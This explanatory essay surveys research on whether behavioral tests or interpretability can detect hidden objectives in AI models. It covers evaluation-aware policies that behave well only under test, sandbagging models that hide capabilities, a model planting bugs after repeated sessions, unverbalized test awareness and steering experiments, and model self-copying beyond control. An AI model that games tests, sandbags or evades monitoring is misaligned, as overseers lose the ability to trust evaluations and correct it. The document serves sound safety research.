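Comparisons with behavioral methods are more relevant. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which prompting and further training often steered models better than interpretability methods did. To test auditing tools, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models with planted behaviors that were trained not to confess. It measured how often an AI investigator identified the behavior with each tool. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat. The three best tools were all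 behavioral and had a second AI model write many different prompts for the target model. With these, the investigator succeeded between 51.6% and 58.0% of the time.

Sparse autoencoders helped little in this experiment, and steering the models toward honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Internal methods did raise the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents and received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They had no such advantage on the harder targets, which probably matter more.

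The best reply comes from Nanda himself, who argues that a poor detector can still be worth having if its mistakes differ from those of the other detectors. If behavioral tests missed 40% of hidden objectives, an internal method missed 60%, and the misses were independent, only 24% would escape both. If the internal method missed everything the tests missed, it would add nothing, and 40% would still escape. Adding more behavioral tests may be closer to the second case, because a model that recognizes tests can use that ability to pass all of them.

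Some evidence suggests that internal errors do differ. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studied two model organisms that gave the same denial of a hidden goal, though one was telling the truth and the other was lying. Probes could distinguish the two using their activations, which nobody could have done from the denials alone. However, the goals were planted, and the same researchers report mixed results from direct comparisons between probes and behavioral monitors, so we don't yet know how often the extra signal would be useful in practice.

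In later statements, Nanda maintains both his pessimism and his reply to it. In December 2025 he announced that his team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it could measure progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still lists evidence whose errors differ from those of other methods as one of the field's advantages. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described himself as a convert to probes and called for a portfolio of methods. He would presumably regret a lag but not think it removed the only thing keeping people safe.

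Nanda's view of sparse autoencoders also became more specific. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he said that they do worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, but are "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations nobody expected. A developer looking for a hidden objective may well not know what it is, so the benchmarks on which sparse autoencoders do worst could understate what the developer would lose without them.

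### Testing on the first day

Behavioral tests remain usable during an interpretability lag because they score only a model's outputs and require no knowledge of its architecture. A developer can run its existing tests on a model with a new architecture as soon as training ends and compare the results with those of older models.

Internal methods have no such head start. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team concedes that much interpretability work doesn't transfer well, although they expect the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models. A developer with a fixed budget might do better to spend it on more realistic tests than on rebuilding tools that revealed little about the last model.

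The difference is partly one of degree, since a linear probe can read any neural network's activations, even if validating the probe takes time.

The strength of the day-one argument also depends on what else the tests assume. For example, the three best tools in *AuditBench* all rely on how current chat models generate text and learn to play the assistant. With one, the investigator writes the beginning of the model's answer and has the model continue it. Another has the model write the user's next message, and the third drops the chat format and has the model continue plain text. These techniques might be impossible to use on a model that generated text differently, or might reveal nothing about it.

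Tests that rely on chain of thought assume more about the architecture than tests of answers and actions do, because they require a model that reasons in words. In March 2025, Nanda warned against designing models to keep their intermediate reasoning as vectors instead. Evaluators could still score such a model's answers and actions on the first day, but they could not read its reasoning, as Nanda's team did to solve the shutdown puzzle.

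The argument that a lag changes little is strongest for tests that check only a model's final actions, such as whether it disabled a script or sent data somewhere it should not have, because those tests would work on almost any architecture. But they would still leave the developer guessing about the model's motives, which are the hard part of evaluating a scheming model.

### Harmless, or merely weak today?

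One way to sort these arguments is to ask which would still hold if interpretability became excellent tomorrow. Konrad and colleagues' argument would, because people who can check a system's outputs, limit its use and withdraw it in time may not need to see its internals, even if they could see them perfectly. A lag is close to harmless for uses like that.

The day-one argument would also hold, because it rests on what behavioral tests can do rather than on the limits of interpretability. But it supports calling a lag harmless only if test results still mean the same thing on the new architecture and the tests cover what the developer needs to know.

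The release record supports the view that interpretability has been weak, or that developers have not committed to using it. It would be a poor guide once the tools had improved, because developers would then have findings worth acting on. Nanda's argument about reliability also concerns weak tools, and it fits poorly with calling a lag harmless. If neither interpretability nor behavioral evidence is reliable on its own, a developer has less reason to be comfortable with only one.

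## What can a clean behavioral record not rule out?

A clean behavioral record cannot rule out a model that behaves well when its input looks like a test and differently elsewhere. More testing of the same kind does not help, because such a model passes the extra tests too. This is the indistinguishability argument, the main reason to think that during an interpretability lag a developer loses something that better tests could not replace.

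### Two policies that pass the same tests

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Policy A might always refuse to leak customer data, while policy B leaks it unless the input shows signs of being a test, such as an oddly tidy fictional company. If all of an evaluator's tests show those signs, both policies produce the same results, and a thousand more such tests would not distinguish them.

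Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a theorem. A testing procedure E can observe only a finite set, H_E, of the interactions a model could have. A hypothesis θ about the model's alignment specifies how the model would act in every possible interaction, including untested ones. The resulting policy is π_θ(a | h, z), the probability of action a given the interaction so far, h, and any cue, z, about whether this is a test. Santos-Grueiro counts a model as evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on z, even if it has no concept of a test.

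Two hypotheses are behaviorally equivalent under E if they give every possible set of test results D the same probability:

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for all D.

Behavioral tests can verify a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it on those tests. The theorem assumes that the tests cover a finite set of interactions (H_E), that the model could have a policy that responds to the cue, and that two hypotheses agree on everything in H_E but differ outside it. Under these assumptions, no behavioral test within E can tell the two hypotheses apart.

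The probability of a test transcript is the probability of the evaluator's inputs multiplied by the probability of the model's actions, averaged over the cues that might be present. The evaluator's inputs have the same probability under both hypotheses, and by assumption so do the model's actions. The transcript is therefore equally probable under both hypotheses.

The theorem depends almost entirely on that last assumption, because tests cannot separate two policies that agree on everything tested. It shows that more data from the same procedure will not solve the problem, but it doesn't establish how likely a real model is to have a policy like B. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional, and explicitly does not claim that good behavior implies deception or that behavioral testing is useless.

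He does show that such policies can exist. In a simulation, an agent crosses a small grid that contains a bridge and fatal lava. Every test layout has guardrails around the bridge, but only half of the layouts in later use do. One policy always takes the safe path, while another takes it only where it detects plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut. Over 100,000 runs, the first policy failed 0.009% of the time in testing and the second 0.008%. In later use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

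Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples. He trained it to output a "refuse" label when he told it in the instructions that it was being evaluated, and a "comply" label when he told it that it was deployed. When he used exactly the same instructions with new prompts, the model output the intended label every time.

He offers this in reply to people who expect training to favor simpler policies without a switch. It seems only a partial reply, because he trained the switch in directly, and ordinary training might still produce one only rarely.

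### How much can a cue change behavior?

In practice, cues are imperfect, and a model may not be able to reliably distinguish testing from use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that the less the cues reveal, the less the model's behavior can differ between the two.

Let R be the setting, either evaluation or deployment, and let Z be everything the model sees. Each action causes some loss between 0 and a maximum B. The policy risk gap, Δ, is the difference between the average loss in evaluation and the average loss in deployment. The theorem states that

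Δ ≤ B√(2 I(Z; R)),

where I(Z; R) is the mutual information between Z and R, a measure of how much the model's input reveals about the setting. It is zero if the input reveals nothing.

The model's action can depend on the setting only through its input, so the action cannot carry more information about the setting than the input does. If the actions carry little information about the setting, the model must take each action about equally often in both settings. If no action causes a loss greater than B, the average losses in the two settings must then be close.

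The protection disappears quickly as the model gets better at telling tests from real use. Suppose the two are equally common and a single cue lets the model guess correctly 55% of the time. The bound then allows a gap of about 10% of the maximum loss, which is already uncomfortable if B stands for a catastrophe. If the model can guess correctly 95% of the time, the bound allows a gap of more than 99% and is practically useless.

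The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded and that an action counts as equally harmful in both settings. It also allows for a worst-case model that exploits every cue. An appendix gives a bound that is twice as loose, which changes the percentages but not the pattern. Santos-Grueiro does not offer any of this as a safety guarantee. The mutual information is usually impossible to calculate for long interactions, in which weak cues can add up. A high value would show only that the model could behave differently in deployment.

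He also tried training models to lose the cue by penalizing internal representations that let a small classifier identify the setting. One planted flaw made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. In a Qwen model, the flaw survived every strength of this training he tried. In a Llama model, it vanished at some strengths and came back at higher ones. No training setting carried over reliably between the two model families. The cue may also remain even when a classifier can't find it.

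### Counting clean tests

Sampling sets a separate limit, even for a model that cannot recognize a test. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so zero failures in n trials shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. A model with that failure rate would fail 10,000 times in ten million uses.

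The bound also applies only to the distribution the trials came from. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that involves no deception. One clinical system passes a question about drug interactions straight to a model. Another uses the same model with software that makes it first ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies. The two systems behave differently, so tests of the model alone cannot predict how either will behave. Interpretability would not help much either, because the difference comes from software outside the model.

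A clean result is much stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the hypothesis that a model's rate of harmful output is p with the hypothesis that it is half of p. With 520 prompts, a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by nearly 14 if p is 1%, but by only 1.3 if p is 0.1%. Even a clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds if p is below about 14 in a million.

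Developers may also worry about kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that bounds the probability of a new kind of failure in the next session. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can keep testing until the bound falls below a chosen threshold. The procedure requires a way to tell from the output whether a failure occurred, and inputs drawn from the deployment distribution, or from another distribution if the developer knows how the two differ.

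A hidden objective could defeat both requirements. If a model responds to an unidentified cue, the developer does not know which difference to correct for. If the model plants a flaw that looks like an honest mistake, reviewers may record it as one or miss it.

### What is a pass worth?

The 3/n bound assumes that trials are independent, but a model that recognizes tests may pass thousands of them for the same reason. Kaur notes that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, that strategy limits the total information the tests can provide. Many transcripts may then give the developer little more evidence than a few would.

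Take an illustrative case in which the prior probability of a hidden objective is 5% and a sound model passes an alignment audit 95% of the time. If a model with a hidden objective passes only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the probability to

(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 1.1%.

If a model with a hidden objective also passes 95% of the time, the probability that a model has one stays at 5% after a pass. The audit is equally hard for a sound model in both cases, so we can't tell from its difficulty how strong the evidence from a pass is.

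Repeating the audit helps only in the first case, where a second, independent pass would lower the probability of a hidden objective to about 0.2%. In the second case, a hundred passes would leave it at 5%. A model with a hidden objective might even be more careful than a sound one. If it always passed, a pass would raise the probability slightly, to 5.2%.

Nobody knows how often a frontier model with a hidden objective would pass a behavioral audit, and that rate matters most here. Developers can measure it on model organisms, but a flaw that researchers planted may be easier or harder to find than one that arose in training. If a model with a hidden objective would pass about as often as a sound one, a pass barely changes the developer's estimate of how likely the model is to have such an objective. That estimate then depends on other evidence, such as what the training rewarded and how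 earlier models turned out.

### Which claims can tests support?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws and standards have begun to ask for assurances that behavioral tests cannot give. They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence does not support the inference to the claim. A fragile claim may still be true, but it becomes a problem when regulators treat it as better established than it is.

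They sort claims by the evidence each one needs:

| Type of claim | Behavioral evidence | Evidence from internals |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias, or robustness | Sufficient | Not needed |
| A capability is present | Sufficient | Not needed |
| A hidden objective is absent | Insufficient | Needed |
| Deception is absent | Insufficient | Needed |

The table has no row for the absence of a dangerous capability, but Seth and Sankarapu say elsewhere in the paper that behavioral tests cannot verify a limit on catastrophic capability either. This fits the indistinguishability argument, since a model that recognizes a test could deliberately underperform on it.

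They call the resulting problem the audit gap, the difference between the access to a model that a rule's evidence requires and the access that independent verifiers can get. They rank access on a five-level scale that starts with behavior alone, and apply it to 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks. They judge that California's SB-53, a law on frontier AI, relies on evidence that requires access verifiers do not currently have. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework, does best because behavioral tests can support many of its claims.

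Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that these ratings involve a good deal of judgment, and they checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal text. They would reconsider their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence.

They also call mechanistic interpretability too immature to close the gap on its own, so they propose only a voluntary pilot of internal evidence. "Needed" in the table therefore does not mean that today's tools would be enough. An interpretability lag would change little at first for outside verifiers, who mostly see only behavior. It would immediately hurt developers, who can study their own models' internals.

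### Does the argument prove too much?

No finite amount of evidence can rule out every policy that would lead to bad behavior later. A car that has started every morning for ten years might contain a part designed to fail tomorrow, but its owner would be foolish to stop driving it for that reason. If we rejected behavioral testing merely because it is finite, we would also have to reject most of what anyone knows about machines.

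Interpretability research shares a limit with behavioral testing, because researchers also examine internals on a finite set of inputs. If a switch left no trace in the model's activations until something triggered it, a probe run during the tests would miss it just as the tests did. Santos-Grueiro says internal evidence can separate two policies if their internal computations differ on some of the tested interactions, but does not claim that current interpretability tools are good enough to provide robust guarantees.

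This objection shows that ordinary inference from tests still works, at least for common failures that do not depend on whether the model is being watched. Kaur's calculations show that a clean result can be strong evidence against such failures. But the car's owner has no reason to think that the car starts because someone is checking, while the developer of a model that can recognize tests has a specific reason to suspect that its behavior in tests is unrepresentative.

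Internal methods may also have an advantage in this case. Policy B works only if the model processes the cue and the cue affects its action during the test itself, so researchers may be able to detect this process even while the model behaves well. They would have to show that recognizing the test causes the good behavior, not just that the model recognizes the test.

### Recognizing tests and keeping the secret

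A real model would have to recognize tests reliably and avoid revealing its aim, perhaps across thousands of conversations. Santos-Grueiro's bound supports this objection, because a model with little information about whether it is being tested can behave only slightly differently in tests than in actual use.

The switch in his fine-tuned Llama model later broke down when he reworded the instructions that announced an evaluation or deployment. Across 2,880 reworded cases, the model produced a valid label in only a third. It chose "refuse" in 959 of the 960 valid answers, even when the instructions were meant to signal deployment. He sees the breakdown as another reason to distrust inferences from evaluations. It also suggests that a crude switch may be hard to keep working, and that rewording tests is an easy way to look for one.

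Good behavior is still evidence of good aims in models that are bad at recognizing tests or at concealment. Anthropic drew that inference about its earlier Claude models, but the inference is weaker for frontier models, which can already distinguish tests from real use at rates well above chance. A model with something to hide might also deliberately underperform on tests of concealment.

A model also doesn't have to recognize every test to pass them all. It could behave well by default and misbehave only when it was confident that the situation was real. As a hypothetical example, suppose a cue that triggers misbehavior appears in 1% of real sessions but only one in 100,000 test sessions. Then 3,000 tests would have about a 3% chance of including the cue at least once, while ten million real sessions would include it about 100,000 times.

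*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers triggers that are rare in testing but common in use. It proves that if testers can expect to encounter such a trigger only a few times at most, no method that uses only inputs and outputs can reliably estimate the risk in deployment. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that models often have such triggers. Srivastava lists interpretability among the safeguards that worst-case assurance would then require, along with limits on architecture, guarantees from training, and monitoring of deployment.

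### Monitored use

A developer can partly answer the argument by watching the model at work, because real use is not a test. If policy B leaks data during ordinary work, and someone is checking for leaks, its record will soon differ from policy A's. This is why Anthropic put so much weight on internal use in its case for Claude Mythos Preview. Developers can also make evaluations more realistic before release. Li and colleagues cite a method that evaluates a candidate model on a stream of user interactions and estimates how often known failures occur.

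Monitoring preserves much of the case for behavioral evaluation. It can expose a model that behaves well only in artificial tests, if the misconduct is recognizable. A model that behaves well in use only because it is monitored still does no harm while the monitors remain effective. Seth and Sankarapu accept a similar point about control protocols, which are deployment rules that limit the damage a model could do even if it is misaligned. They say that these protocols limit risk as long as they work, but do not show whether the model has a hidden objective.

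The indistinguishability argument can still apply in another form, however, because a model's behavior may depend on whether anyone is watching. A clean record of monitored use would then be weak evidence about unmonitored use. A model might also misbehave only once it has access to a system that the developer has so far kept out of its reach.

Evidence from public use also arrives too late to inform the decision to release a model. This delay may be acceptable for failures that the developer can notice and repair. If a model starts writing faulty code, the developer can withdraw the model and fix the code. But the developer may no longer be able to withdraw a model that has already copied itself to computers outside the developer's control.

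## What have internal methods found that behavioral tests missed?

Internal methods have found hidden objectives, but only in models that researchers built to have them. In models meant for real use, these methods have mostly either shown that a model can detect that it is being tested without writing this in its output, or explained strange behavior that staff had already noticed. Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview's internals at length and found no coherent hidden objective by any method.

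### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had four teams investigate a model without telling them what was wrong with it. The model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, whose training Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe. Its makers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional scientific paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases while concealing that it was doing so. The resulting model had dozens of odd habits, some trivial and some harmful, all driven by the single objective of getting high scores from a flawed reward model.

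Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. The teams differed in their access to the training data as well as to the model's internals, so the result can't be credited to interpretability alone. Some of the methods were behavioral, such as having the model write the user's next message. The interpretability tools that worked in Anthropic's early experiments with this target did so by helping auditors trace the odd habits back to the training data. A team that could search that data could find the objective without interpreting the model's activations.

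This dependence was clearer in a later version of the game, in which an AI agent replaced the human teams. The agent could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful autoencoder may have been little more than a search engine for incriminating text. In a real model, the text responsible might be extremely rare, or the objective might not come from any particular documents.

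They therefore ran the game without the training data. They trained a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, on generic text and gave it to an AI agent that could also talk to the target. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the agent won 12% to 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, agents won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability methods. In a typical win, the agent asked a question that brought out one of the habits, read the descriptions of the target's activations during the answer, and found one that labeled the habit as a known bias of reward models.

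This is the clearest published case of an internal method finding something that conversation almost never revealed, but the result should be discounted somewhat. To win, the agent had to show that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended the older grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internals. The new tool helped agents see what the habits had in common, which a list of odd behaviors doesn't establish, but it did not help them find significantly more habits.

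The researchers also knew where to read activations, because earlier work on this model had located the relevant representation just before the middle of the network. When they trained the tool on a later layer instead, its descriptions often mentioned particular habits but not the idea that connected them. An auditor who did not already know the answer would have to guess the layer or try several. The tool also did not help agents that could search only the target's early training data, because a simple search turned up the invented paper almost immediately.

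Repeating an audit that succeeds 12% to 15% of the time would not make it reliable, because the auditor has no answer key to show which reports are correct. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, ten runs would have about a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report, but they would also produce eight or nine wrong ones. The tool would still be useful for suggesting explanations to check, which is roughly how Anthropic uses it.

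### Anthropic's later exercises

In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists the game alongside later exercises in which it tested parts of its alignment audit on models with planted flaws. The report gives the total as four exercises but describes five.

| Target | How Anthropic investigated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A Claude Haiku 3.5 model with a subtle hidden flaw (the 2025 game) | Human investigators, with some of the methods later used on Mythos Preview | They found the flaw and its cause |
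| Claude Sonnet 3.5, instructed to show one of ten quirks | Automated behavioral audit, with no human help | It found 7 of 10 |
| Four Claude Sonnet 4 variants with subtle misalignment | Automated behavioral audit, then a brief manual review | It rated all four as less aligned than their baselines |
| Three Claude Sonnet 4.5 saboteurs, mixed with two benign models | A person working with an automated auditing agent | They identified all three and flagged neither benign model |
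| A model that planted bugs only after repeated use with the same memory file | Alignment audit | The audit missed it, but monitoring detected the behavior |

Many of these successes came from behavioral methods. The automated behavioral audit produced the results for the ten quirks and the four subtly misaligned variants without reading any activations.

Most of the targets were fairly easy, though. Anthropic says it extensively optimized only the 2025 model to make the flaw hard to discover. The ten quirks came from instructions rather than training, and nobody had explicitly trained the three saboteurs to conceal their actions. The samples are also small, and a method that caught only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

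Anthropic could see that each Sonnet 4 variant scored worse than a matching baseline without the planted flaw, but a real audit of a new model would have no such baseline. The manual review did find deception in all four variants that would have triggered a major investigation. It also found concerning behavior in all four baselines, though less of it, because of how Anthropic had trained them.

The three quirks that the behavioral audit missed are more informative. One was quietly underperforming on research, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary lack of skill. Anthropic considers that kind of flaw relevant to the risks it worries about most.

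The model that planted bugs escaped detection for a different reason. It misbehaved only after several sessions that shared a memory file, and the audit never created those conditions. Reading its activations during the audit might not have helped either. Anthropic's monitoring detected the behavior when it occurred, and the company's tools for screening training data flagged the examples that had taught the model to behave this way. More varied behavioral tests would have been an obvious remedy.

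### What the tools added on a shared benchmark

Behavioral tools did better on average in *AuditBench*, the collection of 56 models with planted behaviors, but internal tools made a large difference in some cases. One model had a political leaning that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The AI investigator identified the leaning in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. It succeeded in 8 runs with sparse autoencoders, whose topic-related features prompted it to ask the right questions, and in 14 with an activation oracle, the tool that answers questions about activations.

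But two of the behavioral tools succeeded in 15. Another flaw made the model treat one group of users differently from everyone else, and none of the internal tools helped with it. A behavioral tool that made the model write messages as if it were the user succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another. The model tended to write messages from members of the favored group, which revealed the flaw.

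The internal tools performed poorly partly because the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not always follow up on what they revealed. In one case, sparse autoencoder features pointed almost directly to a planted coding shortcut, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It made similar mistakes with behavioral evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it to narrow as agents improve.

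The tools caused other failures. Steering the models toward honesty often made them claim misalignment they did not have, so the investigator wasted effort on false leads. On models with the stronger training against confession, giving the investigator an internal tool lowered its success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

Behavioral tools also struggled on the hardest targets, the models that had learned their behavior from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training like theirs tends to leave readable traces in a model's internals, so a flaw that came from broader training could be harder for internal tools to find than these results suggest.

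### Models that pretend to be weaker

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could catch a model that sandbags, meaning it conceals a capability by doing badly on tests. In a game run largely by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

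In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts, and apply linear probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, while coin flips would average 2.5. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other, and labeled all three benign models as sandbaggers.

The red team had defeated the behavioral methods by training the sandbaggers to imitate the outputs of a weaker model. This comes close to a practical version of the indistinguishability argument, since a transcript from a model that can't solve a problem looks much like one from a model imitating that failure. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger across many of the tests. But the benign models' odd habits also triggered them, and the blue team had trouble deciding what the scores meant and how far to trust them.

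In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the one the team had missed. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes improved benign models too. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training to remove sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it.

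This method changes a model's weights, but it is a behavioral method because the investigators judge the result by test scores. It was the most effective one in the game, and it did not require anyone to understand the model's internals. It may work less well on a model that deliberately underperforms without having been trained to, since Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models could be unusually easy to unlock. On the other hand, the red team trained the underperformance in directly, which left no chain of thought about it for a monitor to catch. The trial and main game together used ten models and only one blue team, too few to give reliable detection rates for any method.

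### Measuring unspoken awareness of a test

Researchers have no known correct answers for what is inside a production model, so they must check their readings of its internals indirectly. They have done this most thoroughly for unverbalized evaluation awareness.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested. They picked 50 random tokens the model had written in each transcript and used a natural language autoencoder to describe the activation at each one. A second model judged whether each description referred to a test. If any of the 50 did, the researchers counted Opus as aware in that transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the second model 97% of the time.

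By this measure, the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic reports a rate of 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding problems. The rate was below 1% in conversations from users who agreed to share their data.

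The measure counts a transcript as aware if even one of 50 descriptions mentions a test, which makes it sensitive to mistakes. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and these errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be wrongly counted as aware. The low rate in ordinary conversations is reassuring. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, the measure flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

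The measure also moved in the expected direction when the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. Measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, though some of the differences were within the noise. It rose when they steered the model toward representations of being tested and fell when they steered it away.

The measure can still miss awareness that the model states in writing. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it, the measure detected suspicion of a test less often than the model wrote about it, because the 50 random tokens often fell outside the short passage where the model mentioned its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates to compare one evaluation with another, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

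Anthropic applied the same tool to Claude Mythos Preview at the point just before each of the model's replies, excluding audit scenarios that openly mentioned testing. It found no awareness of being tested in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and some awareness in 7.6%, most of which the model did not verbalize. In one scenario, a company instructed the model to add undisclosed advertisements to cooking advice. Nothing in the model's replies suggested suspicion, but the descriptions of its activations referred to an evaluation of its authenticity.

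The rate of unverbalized awareness depends heavily on whether it is measured per turn, per conversation or per investigation. Anthropic found none in 71.3% of individual conversations, which leaves about 29% with at least some. This is much higher than the 7.6% of turns that showed it, partly because a conversation contains several turns. If turns were independent of each other, a conversation of four turns would have about a 27% chance of including at least one that showed awareness. Most full investigations, which can contain many conversations, showed some awareness, perhaps because some end with an open discussion of the test. In ordinary internal coding work, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed any, or roughly 0.3%.

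Rates were especially high in some scenarios, including ones about the model's own shutdown and ones that gave it a lot of autonomy when the stakes were high. Developers can't wait until real use to learn how a model behaves in these situations. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between these scenarios and the others, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't show how the model would have scored if it had believed the same scenarios were real.

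### Suppressing the awareness

Anthropic examined that question more directly with activation steering, which it had also used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It suppressed three directions in Mythos Preview's activations, and it found each by comparing pairs of prompts about an AI agent. The prompts in the first set of pairs differed in whether the agent recognized a test, those in the second in whether anyone was monitoring the agent's outputs, and those in the third in whether the agent behaved differently under observation.

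Steering can disrupt a model regardless of what the direction represents, so Anthropic also suppressed directions derived from pairs of irrelevant sentences, such as one about a train arriving and another about it leaving. It set the steering strength at about the highest level that did not noticeably damage the model's writing.

Suppressing each of the three directions made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. The largest change was in its willingness to help someone trying to misuse it. It also followed harmful instructions from the company deploying it somewhat more often. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Power-seeking and self-preservation attempts changed little. Even with its awareness of tests suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

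If Mythos Preview had been concealing a strong tendency to deceive or seek power, and if steering had stopped it from recognizing the tests, this experiment should have produced more deception and power-seeking. The second condition is doubtful because the model may still recognize tests even when suppressing a direction makes it mention them less often. Anthropic also ran the experiment on an early version of the model.

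The effects were somewhat broader in a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported moderate increases in cooperation with misuse, unprompted deception, unfaithful reasoning, and important omissions. Anthropic suggested that awareness of a test may make the model modestly more honest and thorough. But one of the meaningless control directions reduced the model's mentions of tests about as much as the real ones did, so it is hard to know whether steering removed the model's awareness or just disturbed its internals in a way that made it mention tests less.

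### Awareness, wariness or flattery?

The Mythos Preview result has a less worrying interpretation, since suppression affected cooperation with misuse more than anything else. Tests and misuse attempts often look alike, because both may involve a stranger with an implausible story asking for something harmful. The directions Anthropic suppressed might therefore partly represent wariness about the person asking. If so, suppressing them would make the model more gullible, and its extra cooperation would reveal little about what it does when it thinks nobody is checking.

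The measurements from Opus 4.6 count against wariness as a full explanation. A model solving coding problems in SWE-bench Verified has nobody to be wary of, yet the measure detected awareness on about a quarter of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also examined real conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around its safeguards. If the measure detected only wariness, it should have given a positive result for many of these conversations, but the rate stayed low.

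However, those measurements came from descriptions of activations, while the steering experiment used directions computed from pairs of prompts. In Mythos Preview, a probe that Anthropic built from similar pairs agreed only weakly with the descriptions. The steering directions may therefore represent some wariness as well as some awareness of tests. Researchers could try to separate the two by suppressing the directions while the model responds to realistic misuse attempts that it does not represent as tests. If cooperation rose just as much there, wariness would be the better explanation.

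In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that models recognize tests but question why they behave differently during them. They suggest that a model may be giving AI researchers what it expects them to want. This would be a form of sycophancy, the tendency to please whoever is asking, and would not require a hidden objective.

Part of Baek and colleagues' argument concerns models that misbehave even though they probably suspect a test. The researchers told several models that they were talking to real users, but the models still classified 15% to 55% of the conversations as evaluations. They were more likely to do so when the text read like a researcher's. Baek and colleagues argue that a scheming model should behave well if it suspects a test, so misbehavior under these conditions points to some other cause. They acknowledge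 that a sophisticated schemer might not act on every suspicion.

The researchers also looked for the motive in the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. They selected one group of sparse autoencoder features related to pleasing an evaluator and another related to scheming, then compared their activity on responses from monitored and unmonitored conversations. Features about ratings differed most, with an average activation of 0.07 when monitored and 0.04 when unmonitored. Features about getting caught barely changed, at 0.15 and 0.14. But steering the model with features from either group raised its sensitivity to signs of a test by a similar amount, so steering could not distinguish the two motives.

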